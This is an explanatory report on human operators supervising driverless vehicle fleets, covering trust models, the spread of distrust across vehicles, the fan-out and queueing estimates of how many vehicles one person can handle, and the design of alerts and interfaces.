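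It did not fit everyone. Some people, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators", had trust that fluctuated in ways the drones' performance could not explain. Four participants, whom they call "disbelievers", reported almost no trust throughout.

Liu and colleagues' driving study shows a similar pattern on the road. In one drive, average trust began at about 77 out of 100 and rose as the car handled the first five intersections well. It fell sharply when the car braked late at the sixth, then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. A second failure, at the tenth intersection, had a smaller effect than the first.

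The weight of 10 is harder to defend. In two matched comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced trust by 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as correct advice raised it. Even those figures overstate how heavily people weigh failures, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. In the *a*/(*a* + *b*) model, a person whose trust stands at 75 out of 100 would lose about three times as much trust after a failure as they would gain after a success, even if they gave both equal weight.

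The level at which trust settles is a better guide to how much a failure counts relative to a success. If a system is right a fraction *r* of the time, trust in the model settles at *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *s* is the weight of a success and *f* the weight of a failure. Yang and colleagues' adviser was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and average trust after 40 trials was 57, 74 and 82 respectively. If trust had settled by then, a failure counted for roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success in the model. However, the adviser's mistakes were wrong suggestions about a photograph, and an operator who approves a plan that injures somebody may react far more strongly.

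Operators who weight failures heavily because the job is dangerous can count the danger twice. In the earlier example, the threshold for accepting a plan, a 1 in 100 chance of error, already allows for the greater harm of a wrong acceptance. A vehicle that is right 998 times in 1,000 is well within it. But an operator who weights failures ten times as heavily as successes would settle at a trust of about 0.98. If they read that as a 2 in 100 chance of error, they would override plans they should accept.

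Experiments also show influences on trust that the model omits. Yang and colleagues looked at cases where the participant's initial answer was right and the adviser was wrong. Trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's final answer was wrong too, but by 3.7 if the participant kept the right answer. The adviser had made the same kind of error each time, so participants were partly judging it by the outcome. An operator might likewise lose less trust in a vehicle that makes a bad plan when the street happens to be empty, although the plan is just as informative about the vehicle as one that ends in a collision.

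Trust also depends on what people are told after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares messages a robot might give after a failed delivery. A long explanation, covering the mistake and the steps under way to fix it, was the most likely to restore lost trust. When trust was still high, denying responsibility preserved it best, because people blamed something else. This is a risk when a company explains incidents to its own operators, since a denial can keep trust high whether or not it is true.

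Operators also hear about vehicles from each other, and *TIP* (2023) extends the same type of model to this case. If a colleague trusts a robot more than the operator does, the operator's *a* grows in proportion to the difference and to how much the operator trusts the colleague. A respected veteran could therefore change how much a whole shift trusts the vehicles.

Two of Guo and Yang's assumptions fit a driverless fleet badly. The first is that the person learns immediately whether the system succeeded, but an operator who has returned to the pool may never find out what happened to the vehicle. The second is that the system's ability stays constant. Companies update their software, so most of a veteran operator's good experience is with older versions. Because their trust is stable, experienced operators are hard to alarm and therefore slow to notice a bad update.

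### Does one vehicle's failure count against the whole fleet?

The model describes trust in one system, but an operator deals with many vehicles. When one vehicle makes a bad mistake, the operator may lower their trust in that vehicle alone (*component-specific trust*) or in all of them (*system-wide trust*).

In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, participants judged components separately, losing trust in a faulty pump but not in the equipment that worked. Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each gauge with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but the participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system.

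With only two gauges, the bad aid made up half of the system, so some spread of distrust was understandable. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) explains that later studies reduced the bad aid's share by adding gauges. Rice and Geels (2010) used four and still found the effect. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight, and one aid that was only 70% reliable still lowered trust in the other seven, which were perfect. False alarms spread more distrust than missed failures did. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports the same difference both in how people responded to alarms and in how they behaved when an aid stayed silent. If that carries over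 to fleets, one vehicle that keeps sending needless requests could lower operators' trust in the rest.

Rice and colleagues then moved to surveys. In one, 94 people read about a flight, and in the other, 120 people read about a trip in a rental car. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake or that the low-fuel light was faulty, while the rest read the same story without the fault. Those who read about a fault trusted even unrelated equipment less, such as the aircraft's landing gear or the car's brakes. Of the personal characteristics recorded, only a tendency to feel negative about failing automation predicted who would lose more trust.

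*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes the closest test to a fleet, in which four simulated drones labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. The 161 students taking part could check each photograph or accept the label unseen. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Without further information, these students trusted and checked all four drones about equally. When students were told each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response, their trust ratings matched the drones' real accuracy better, but their performance did not improve correspondingly. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), people likewise rated accurate drones as less trustworthy when one of the four was inaccurate,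 and spent longer checking images.

Making the machines look different is not enough to stop distrust of one from spreading to the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, cite an experiment in which a fault in one drone lowered trust in the others even though they differed in colour, size and wing shape. Separate voices worked better in their own study, where 82 students used automatic lighting in four rooms of a simulated smart home and the lighting in one room became unreliable. Trust ratings changed for every room when a single voice assistant served the whole house, but fell only for the faulty room when each room had its own named assistant.

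Expertise may also help operators keep trusting reliable vehicles when another is unreliable. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that one unreliable drone did not significantly lower experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Results from students may therefore not apply to professional operators, though the lack of a significant drop does not prove that trust stayed the same.

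In a real fleet, an operator is often right to let distrust spread from one vehicle to the others. Vehicles that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same scene, so one vehicle's failure is evidence about all of them. Nearly all of these researchers treat this spread as an error, and it was one in their experiments because they had made the other aids perfect. Shaw, however, suggests that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the machines differ. Lopez and colleagues add that a designer may sometimes want distrust to spread, for example in a plant that is safe only if every part works.

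The right amount of spreading therefore depends on the cause of the failure:

| Cause | Vehicles the operator should trust less | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned camera | The one with the camera | Wherever it needs that camera |
| A flaw in shared software | All vehicles with that version | Scenes like the one it misread |
| An outdated map | All vehicles that use the map | The streets that have changed |
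| A wrong answer from a human operator | Perhaps none | Perhaps nowhere, unless the vehicle should have refused |

If a vehicle misreads a temporary traffic light because of a flaw in the fleet's software, the operator should trust the whole fleet less at temporary traffic lights and about as much as before elsewhere. An operator who blames only that vehicle will probably accept the same mistake from the next one, while one who doubts every vehicle everywhere will waste time checking sound plans. Experiments that compare one faulty machine with several perfect ones cannot show whether distrust spreads to the other machines only in similar situations or in all situations.

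Operators seldom know the cause of a problem when they have to respond, and they can hardly form a separate opinion of each vehicle in a fleet like Waymo's. With 3,000 vehicles, an operator could answer 1,000 requests without encountering most of the fleet, and would encounter few vehicles more than once. Some distrust of one vehicle will inevitably spread to others, and so will some trust. Good experience with one vehicle is a reason to trust another that runs the same software, but a much weaker reason to trust a different company's vehicle. Misplaced trust is therefore a danger for the outside firms that might one day serve several fleets from one room.

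### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust mainly by asking people about it or by watching what they do. People may give a single rating after each trial or complete a long questionnaire, and the choice of questions affects the result. At the end of an experiment by Yang and colleagues, people whose picture-recognition aid had been right 90% of the time reported average trust of 82 out of 100 on a single rating, 72 on an eight-item questionnaire by Muir and Moray, and 65 on a twelve-item one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Muir and Moray's items mostly concern whether the system does its job and behaves predictably. The longer questionnaire also includes items on whether the system is deceptive or underhanded, which don't suit a picture-recognition aid well.

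A trust score of 65 for a system that is right 90% of the time doesn't prove that the operator trusts it too little, because the two numbers are on different scales. Questionnaires are better for comparing people, or the same person before and after a software update, than for judging whether trust is at the right level. Frequent questions would also interrupt an operator's work, which is one reason Guo and Yang wanted to predict trust from the robot's record.

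Behavioural measures of trust avoid interrupting the operator. In an operations centre, they might include how often an operator accepts plans, how long they look before answering and how many camera views they open. But *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* notes that some researchers define trust as reliance itself. Two studies of "trust" may therefore be measuring different things.

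In experiments, people's reported trust in automation does not always match how they use it. In Lopez and colleagues' single-voice smart home, trust ratings changed for all four rooms, yet people reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty one. Whether distrust appeared to spread through the house therefore depended on whether it was measured by survey or by use.

For *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) had 16 people drive through construction zones in a simulator. The automation never failed, but the drivers did not know this. In their model, each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and mental workload, and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. For most participants, reliance depended on trust, perceived risk or both.

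An operator's trust can change substantially without any visible effect. If an operator's behaviour changes only when trust falls below 60, a fall from 90 to 70 does not show in the log, and a further fall to 55 looks like a sudden loss of confidence. Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same, because the scene looks riskier or the workload rises. Workload mattered for only one driver, which the researchers think is probably because the drivers had no second task. An operator with a queue of requests does have one, so workload may matter more in an operations centre.

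Questionnaires and acceptance rates can't show whether an operator's trust is well calibrated unless someone also checks whether the vehicle was right. Suppose two operators each review the same 100 plans, five of which are wrong. One rejects the five wrong plans, and the other rejects five good ones. Both accept 95% of the plans and might answer a questionnaire the same way, but the second operator has approved all five wrong plans.

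## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

An operator may check a plan less carefully when five vehicles need help than when one does, so the number of vehicles each operator supervises affects how operators rely on them. It also affects whether a driverless service can make money. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that with one operator per vehicle, the only saving over a driver in the car would be the lower wages from outsourcing.

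### The fan-out formula

*Fan-out* is the number of vehicles one operator can handle at an acceptable standard. The basic estimate comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, in which Olsen and Goodrich studied people directing several robots at once. The estimate depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the person ignores it, and *interaction time*, which is how long the person takes to help it.

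Each robot alternates between these two states, so it takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the whole cycle. The person runs out of time when these fractions add up to one, which gives

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a vehicle drives for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds. The vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention in every 630, so the fan-out is 630/30, or 21. After helping one vehicle, the operator has exactly enough time to help the other 20 before the first one needs help again.

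In ordinary driving, the neglect time (how long a vehicle can go without attention) is close to zero, so the fan-out (how many vehicles one person can handle) is close to one. An operator who drives one vehicle remotely has to leave all the others. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares remote-control interfaces, repeats an open question from earlier research about how many extra operators those other vehicles would then need.

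Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes raises the fan-out from 21 to 41, and so does halving the interaction time to 15 seconds. But a higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot has a longer neglect time simply because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A taxi company could also raise its fan-out by slowing its cars, but its passengers would arrive later.

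### Waiting

The figure of 21 assumes that each request arrives just as the operator finishes the one before, but real requests bunch together. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* suggests estimating staff numbers with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The table below applies a standard queueing model to the same example, with both times varying randomly around their averages (in exponential distributions).

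| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33% | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds |
| 14 | 63% | 36 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds |

With 21 vehicles, each one waits more than a minute and a half for 30 seconds of help, and the operator has very little idle time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Staying within that threshold would limit the operator in this example to about 15 vehicles.

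Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each vehicle in the example waits an extra minute, the result falls from 21 vehicles to between 7 and 8. A waiting vehicle doesn't use up the operator's time as one being helped does, but it is still below the acceptable standard. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit and warn against reading it as a prediction.

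In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Some drones waited in a queue while the person dealt with another. Others waited because the person had not noticed that they needed anything, for example after forgetting a drone and leaving it circling. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting when the mission needed few changes and 72% when it needed many.

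Including waiting time lowered the estimated number of vehicles one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on the operator's software. The estimate fell least with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The version that predicted busy periods and recommended changes did badly, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain. Cuts of that size would reduce 21 vehicles to between 7 and 13.

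Driverless vehicles that request help should spend less time waiting for an operator, because the operator does not have to notice the problem first. This depends on the vehicles detecting their own difficulties, and the operator still has to understand each new scene.

### Switching from one scene to another

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. They think understanding the situation is probably the largest limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, however capable the robots are. An operator who switches to a new vehicle and sees only its front camera has to find out, or remember, what is beside and behind it.

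Software can choose the next vehicle for the operator, as Tesla's and Waymo's systems do. This saves time, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that the operator may take longer to understand the robot's situation without knowing why the software picked it. They also expect mixed fleets to be harder to supervise, since the operator has to recall what each type of robot can do.

Nobody can say how much of the 30 seconds in the example the operator would spend understanding the scene. Cummings and Mitchell tried to measure this time separately but could not, because their records of mouse movements showed which drone a person was working on but not when the person understood its situation.

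### How trust changes the number

Neglect time depends on the operator's trust as well as on the vehicle. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated it by measuring how long simulated robots could run alone, but the figure was consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people gave the robots shorter goals than they could manage, because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. People also redirected robots that were heading into dead ends, which was often sensible, so not every early intervention was a sign of undertrust.

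Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long the robot can run unaided and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets the maximum fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. In their experiment, the two most common older models overestimated the fan-out people achieved. The new model predicts a larger shortfall the further the person's estimate is from the robot's real ability.

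Calibration therefore affects staffing as well as safety. Suppose the vehicle in the example can still drive on its own for 10 minutes, but an operator who undertrusts it checks it every 4 minutes. The formula then gives 9 vehicles. An operator who overtrusts it to drive for 20 minutes may feel able to handle 41. If the vehicles don't ask for help, each will then spend up to half its time in trouble before the operator checks it. Operators' opinions of how many vehicles they can handle are therefore poor evidence of how many they should have.

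### The Coventry experiment

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attribute much of this variation to studies that combined watching the vehicles with helping them, since some kinds of help take far longer than others. Their own study tested only watching.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a study in which 24 participants each monitored fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles, for 15 minutes per fleet. A 50-inch screen showed video from the front of each vehicle as it drove around a simulation of Coventry, England. The vehicles stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average, and the participant had to decide whether each stop was ordinary or the vehicle was stuck. The participant then assigned any stuck vehicle to another,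 hypothetical operator.

Some of the stops were deliberately hard to judge. A vehicle might stay stopped after the light turned green, or stop with no reason given. About once every 10 minutes, each vehicle either made a stop that the participant had to judge or requested help. A participant therefore faced four or five of these events in a trial with three vehicles, and 13 or 14 with nine.

Participants were most aware of the situation with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, often deciding that a vehicle needed help when it did not. The results for nine are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people could handle a temporary surge to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably".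 The abstract is closer to the data, but both accounts support five to seven as the better range for ordinary work.

The basic formula would have predicted a much larger fleet. According to Coventry University, participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. With 13 seconds of attention every 10 minutes, the fan-out would be about 47. The formula counts only the time an operator spends on vehicles in difficulty, but the operator also has to look at vehicles that turn out to be fine.

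### Why too little work can look like undertrust

When participants monitored three vehicles, they behaved as if they trusted the vehicles too little. This tendency did not stand out when the same participants monitored larger fleets, although the vehicles there were no more capable. A low opinion of the vehicles is therefore an unlikely explanation, and having too little to do is a better one.

A person supervising three vehicles can keep watching a stopped one until it moves again. Bogg and Birrell found that the longer a stop lasted, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted about 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see the passengers' progress. One participant said that as time passed without news, a deliberate stop began to seem like a malfunction.

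Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to *action bias*, a preference for acting over waiting. They found that a coloured on-screen warning also changed how often people stepped in. An operator supervising seven vehicles is probably looking elsewhere while many of these stops resolve themselves.

A log of interventions doesn't show whether operators step in because they underestimate the vehicles or because they have too little to do. If they underestimate the vehicles, a company can show them how often the vehicles turn out to be right. If they have too little to do, that evidence won't help much, but a few more vehicles or some other work might. Comparing the same operator on quiet and busy shifts would be a fairly good test, because one who overrules the vehicles only on quiet shifts probably doesn't underestimate them.

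Overload can look like overtrust for the same reason. An operator supervising nine vehicles may miss a stuck one because they were looking at the other eight, not because they believed it was all right.

The experiment is a limited guide to staffing. Its participants were experienced drivers but had done little monitoring, so they had not learned from earlier shifts which stops matter. They could also call for help without making a colleague take the vehicle or a passenger wait, whereas a real operator who made three needless calls in an hour would probably get complaints.

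Fifteen minutes is also too short for boredom to set in, particularly when something needs a decision every few minutes. The British rail signallers, who had years of experience with their software, filled quiet time with things like chatting and reading. Too little work may therefore make a novice overactive in the first fifteen minutes but inattentive by the end of a month. The Coventry result doesn't show that five vehicles would keep an operator alert through an eight-hour shift.

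### The Duke workload simulation

Cummings and colleagues at Duke used a computer model to simulate 2,000 whole shifts for a dispatcher at a regional road authority, who handles incidents, watches traffic cameras and posts messages on overhead signs. They built the model from interviews at organisations including the North Carolina Turnpike Authority. In the model, tasks arrive at random intervals and wait in order of priority until the dispatcher is free. Before running the simulations, the team adjusted the model until working dispatchers agreed that it resembled their job.

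They then added three duties: occasionally controlling a publicly owned driverless vehicle, talking to its passengers, and checking on convoys of driverless trucks. There was no public data on how often these would come up, so the team assumed four or five calls a day about individual vehicles and three brief convoy checks an hour, which it considered conservative. The results below are for days without an emergency such as a hurricane.

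| Staffing | Average share of the shift spent busy |
|---|---|
| One dispatcher, existing work only | 76% |
| One dispatcher, with driverless vehicles | 82% |
| One dispatcher, with three times as much vehicle work | 93% |
| Two dispatchers who share everything | 54% each |
| Two dispatchers, one of whom handles only driverless vehicles | 76% and 15% |

Cummings and colleagues treat being busy more than 70% of the time for a sustained period as overload, and less than 30% as a risk of boredom and distraction. By that standard, even modest new duties are too much for one dispatcher. Hiring a specialist for the driverless vehicles does not fix this, because the first dispatcher stays overloaded and the new one has almost nothing to do. Sharing the work puts both in the acceptable range, although coordination takes some time. Even with three times as much vehicle work, two people who shared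 it were busy about 71% of the time.

The result depends heavily on which job was simulated. This dispatcher was over the 70% limit before any driverless vehicle arrived, so almost any new task would have been too much. The simulation supports warning against adding driverless vehicles to a job that is already full. It does not estimate how many robotaxis a dedicated operator could handle, and the team stresses that each organisation would need its own model.

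The exact percentages also deserve little weight. The team's inputs for the specialist add up to about 20 minutes of remote control, 3 minutes of conversation and 25 minutes of convoy checks in every 100 minutes. That is nearly half of the specialist's time, but the model's output is 15%. If the inputs are right, the specialist is reasonably busy, and the case against having one is much weaker.

### Waymo's 43 vehicles per operator

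According to Waymo's figures for February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. This is six to nine times the best range in the Coventry experiment, which was five to seven vehicles, but Waymo's operators only answer requests, while the Coventry participants watched all their vehicles continuously. For its staff to watch that many vehicles each, Waymo would need about 430 to 600 people on duty whenever all 3,000 vehicles were on the road.

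No Waymo operator is responsible for a particular 43 vehicles, because the staff answer requests from a common pool. Pooling greatly reduces waiting. If requests arrive at random and one operator with a separate group of vehicles is busy 70% of the time, about 70% of requests have to wait. If 70 operators share one queue and are equally busy, about 3 requests in 1,000 have to wait. Waymo gains less than this from pooling, because it matches requests with operators certified for them and its count of 70 includes the team that deals with collisions and emergency services. An average also doesn't show surges, when many vehicles need help at once.

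Whether 43 vehicles per operator is too many depends on how often the vehicles ask and how long each answer takes. Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work. If a request takes 30 seconds, the same ratio is compatible with very different working days:

| Requests | Share of staff time spent answering |
|---|---|
| One in every 10 rides | 3% |
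| One per ride | 28% |
| Five in every two rides | 71% |
| Seven in every two rides | 99% |

With one request per 10 rides, the operators would be idle nearly all day and boredom would be the main worry, but with 3.5 requests per ride they would have no time to look at anything properly. How long each request takes matters just as much. If each took two minutes, one request per ride would need more hours than the staff have.

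Outsiders can't tell whether 70 people is more or fewer than the fleet needs without knowing how often its vehicles request help, which Waymo has not disclosed, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. A rising number of vehicles per operator also doesn't prove that the vehicles are improving. Vehicles request help less often when they can handle more situations, but also when they get worse at detecting the situations they can't handle.

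## What should the operator's screen show?

Operators know a vehicle mainly through a screen, which usually shows camera video, a map, the vehicle's status and any alerts. A company can redesign a screen fairly easily, but the change may not affect operators as the designers expect. In the Coventry fleet-monitoring experiment, the researchers expected people to miss more stuck vehicles when a coloured alert was missing, but people intervened more often without it.

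### The amber border

Bogg and Birrell gave participants three aids besides the video from each vehicle. A stopwatch showed how long the vehicle had been stationary. A text message gave the reason for the stop, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", and added a note if the vehicle needed help or might need it. The colour of the border around the video showed the vehicle's estimate of risk.

| Border | Meaning given to participants |
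|---|---|
| Green | The vehicle is not stopped |
| Amber | The vehicle has stopped, probably temporarily, for example at traffic lights |
| Red | The vehicle has stopped, possibly permanently, and cannot determine whether it will be able to move |

The border turned amber when a vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds, which was meant to happen in about 68% of stops. The researchers intended it as a warning, because a vehicle that has stood still for a while is more likely to be stuck. Each participant completed four trials, and to test the warning, the researchers withheld the amber border from one long stop at the end of each trial. Two of these four stops were meant to prompt a call for help, and two were "distractors", which looked similar but needed no help.

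Participants intervened more often when the alert was missing, both at the stops meant to prompt help (p = .004) and at the distractors (p = .002), probably because of the instructions. The researchers thought of amber as a warning, but they had told participants that it meant a temporary stop, so it reassured them. Without it, participants saw a stopwatch running next to a border that presumably still indicated a moving vehicle, and they could reasonably suspect a fault.

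Bogg and Birrell call the alert double-edged because it prevented both needless interventions and some that might have been wanted. They think an unexplained stop creates a tension that people want to resolve by acting, and that the alert relieves this tension by making the vehicle seem aware of its situation. But the border turned amber after 10 seconds whether the vehicle was waiting for a passenger or stuck, so it changed what participants did even though it gave them no information beyond what the stopwatch showed.

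The size of the effect is uncertain. Each participant had only two stops of each kind, so their intervention rate without the alert could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The stops without the alert also always came last in a trial, when participants may have been more tired or more practised. And people who had never seen an amber border might not have reacted to its absence.

The text messages seem to have mattered more than the border. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and did not intervene 94% of the time when it made no request. The length of a stop also mattered. Distractors that drew an intervention lasted 30 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for all distractors.

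The 92% and 94% figures measure how often participants agreed with the vehicle, not how often they were right. Most stops without a request were ordinary, so a careful participant and one who only read the messages would both usually have held back. Their responses would differ when a vehicle was stuck but did not ask for help, for example when it stayed put after the light turned green.

Bogg and Birrell recommend showing a confirming message when a vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. This relies on people's tendency to intervene when they lack reassurance. But an operator who sees no message cannot tell whether the vehicle is unsure, the connection has failed, or they overlooked the message. An explicit statement that the vehicle cannot tell whether it can move, like the red border, seems safer. Some participants also suggested showing passengers' movements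 through interior video or updates, which would help an operator distinguish slow boarding from a malfunction.

### False alarms and misses

An alert can fail by appearing when nothing is wrong (a *false alarm*) or by not appearing when something is wrong (a *miss*). Researchers who study alerts distinguish *compliance* from *reliance*. Compliance means acting on an alert. Reliance, used more narrowly here than elsewhere, means leaving a vehicle alone because no alert has appeared.

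In principle, operators' compliance (responding when an alert appears) should depend on how often alerts are correct, and their reliance (not checking a vehicle when there is no alert) should depend on how often the absence of an alert means that nothing is wrong. False alarms would then make operators slower to respond to alerts, while missed problems would make them check vehicles that had raised none.

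In practice, false alarms seem to do wider damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked which was worse in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and the group's later work found that false alarms reduced both compliance (acting on alerts) and reliance (trusting silence), while misses reduced only reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found the same asymmetry. Compliance was unaffected by how trustworthy the silence was, but reliance depended partly on how often the alerts were right. Some earlier experiments with simulated drones had found the two responses more independent.

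People may also stop using an aid sooner if it gives false alarms than if it misses problems, even when the two kinds of error look alike. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested one possible explanation, that people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own, and found no such preference in a simulated baggage-screening task.

When few stopped vehicles need help, false alarms can outnumber correct alerts. Suppose a fleet's vehicles stop 1,000 times and need help at 50 of those stops. An alert that catches 90% of these flags 45 stops correctly. If it also has a 10% false alarm rate, it flags 95 of the 950 harmless stops, so only 45 of its 140 alerts are correct.

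| Alert | Alerts raised | Alerts that are right | Stuck vehicles missed | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 10% false alarms | 140 | 32% | 5 | 99.4% |
| Catches 90%, with 1% false alarms | About 55 | 83% | 5 | 99.5% |
| Catches 50%, with 1% false alarms | About 35 | 72% | 25 | 97.4% |

The first two alerts miss the same five vehicles, so an operator should trust their silence almost equally. But the experiments suggest that many people would trust the first alert's silence less because of its false alarms, and would then spend time checking vehicles that were almost certainly fine.

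An operator should still look every time the first alert appears, although it is wrong two times out of three. If each look takes 13 seconds, the average response time in Coventry, an operator can check all 140 alerts in about half an hour and find 45 stuck vehicles. Sending a field worker each time without looking would be wasteful. Good calibration here means checking every alert and sending help for about a third of them.

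Better vehicles make this problem harder. If only 5 stops in 1,000 need help, the second alert in the table catches four or five of them and still raises about 10 false alarms. The same alert would then be right 31% of the time, down from 83%. A company that improves its vehicles therefore also has to reduce false alarms, or its operators may respond less to the alerts that remain.

The amber border would be a very poor warning by this standard. If 680 of the 1,000 stops turned a border amber, including all 50 vehicles in need, amber would indicate a real problem only about 7% of the time. It was reasonable to tell participants that an amber stop was probably temporary, but this also gave them a reason to ignore the amber border on the few vehicles that were stuck.

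### Two control-room designs

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built one of the first prototypes of a workplace for supervising driverless shuttles. *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2021) describes a desk with seven screens. Three show video, and the others show a map, the details of one shuttle, a list of disturbances, and a touchscreen for setting points for a shuttle to drive through. The operator has to tick off a list of conditions before a stopped shuttle can continue.

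Twelve professionals from German public transport control centres tried a clickable mock-up over a video call. They dealt with a steering fault, a possible obstacle in front of a sensor, and a suitcase blocking a door. They rated its usability at 5.5 out of 7 and their workload at between 3.5 and 6 out of 21. They rated their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next) as only average, at about 3 out of 5. Kettwich and colleagues think the mock-up's static images may partly explain this.

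The most relevant criticism concerned alerts. Three of the twelve wanted the system to rank disturbances by priority, for instance with passenger emergency calls first, and three wanted new notifications to stand out more. Kettwich and colleagues suggest colours for different levels of urgency, and a sound only for the most urgent notifications. Otherwise there would soon be too many sounds, which would distract the operator's colleagues in the same room.

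A simulator study at Scania, the Swedish truck maker, suggests that operators need more than prominent alerts. Fifteen people recruited within the company each supervised ten simulated driverless trucks travelling between two freight hubs. Each alert came with a sound and appeared in three places: a red-edged banner that vanished after a few seconds, the list of trucks, and a list of alerts that stayed until the operator cleared them. Several participants still missed alerts. They also wanted to know when an alert was important enough to interrupt what they were doing.

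An alert system that ranks trucks only by their own condition can put the wrong truck first. A truck with a minor fault at the entrance to a hub can hold up every truck behind it, while one with a more serious fault in a parking area may hold up none.

In one event in the Scania study, roadworks slowed the trucks but the system gave no alert, so participants could discover the problem only from the delays in the list. They found it harder to diagnose than events in which the system gave them instructions. Their workload ratings were also slightly higher, though the differences between events were not statistically significant.

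Participants preferred a simple diagram of the time gaps between trucks to the map, because they had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and distance on a map was a poor guide to time. A robotaxi operator who has to judge a blocked street would probably want something else. *Introducing ROADS* summarises participants' complaints about remote driving: they wanted a view all around the truck and were unsure when it could resume driving itself.

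Some participants accepted the system's suggestions without much concern about whether they were right. The interviews linked this to low workload, so a low workload score can indicate overtrust as well as good design.

### Choosing, clicking or drawing a path

The screen also determines how an operator gives advice. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues) compares three methods for guiding vehicles through motorway roadworks. The 23 participants, who had no experience of remote operation, used each method with one, two, three and four simultaneous requests. They had 120 seconds per trial to resolve all the requests.

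| Method | What the operator does | Fewest inputs per request without zooming | Workload (out of 20, lower is better) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Chooses one of the paths the system suggests | 3 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Waypoint guidance | Clicks points, which the software joins into a path | 7 | 8.0 | 65 |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws the path by dragging the mouse | 10 | 9.7 | 58 |

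Path planning was also the clear favourite, and it kept vehicles closest to the middle of their lanes. Participants missed more requests as the number of simultaneous requests rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw paths. (The abstract reports lower satisfaction with path planning, but the detailed results show the opposite. Lower scores on that scale are better, which may explain the confusion.)

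Some of this advantage comes from the set-up, since path planning needed far fewer inputs. More importantly for trust, the suggestions always included at least one correct path. Participants could rely heavily on the system without being misled, so the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed if every suggestion had been bad. Colley and colleagues recommend path planning as the default, with waypoints available when the suggestions are unsuitable. That seems sensible, but an operator who rarely uses waypoints may be slow with them and may accept a mediocre suggestion to avoid setting them.

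The ranking of the other two methods is less certain. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people use a pen on a touchscreen to help vehicles in six filmed traffic situations. Participants liked waypoints least and rated drawing a path as more usable, perhaps because drawing is easier with a pen than with a mouse.

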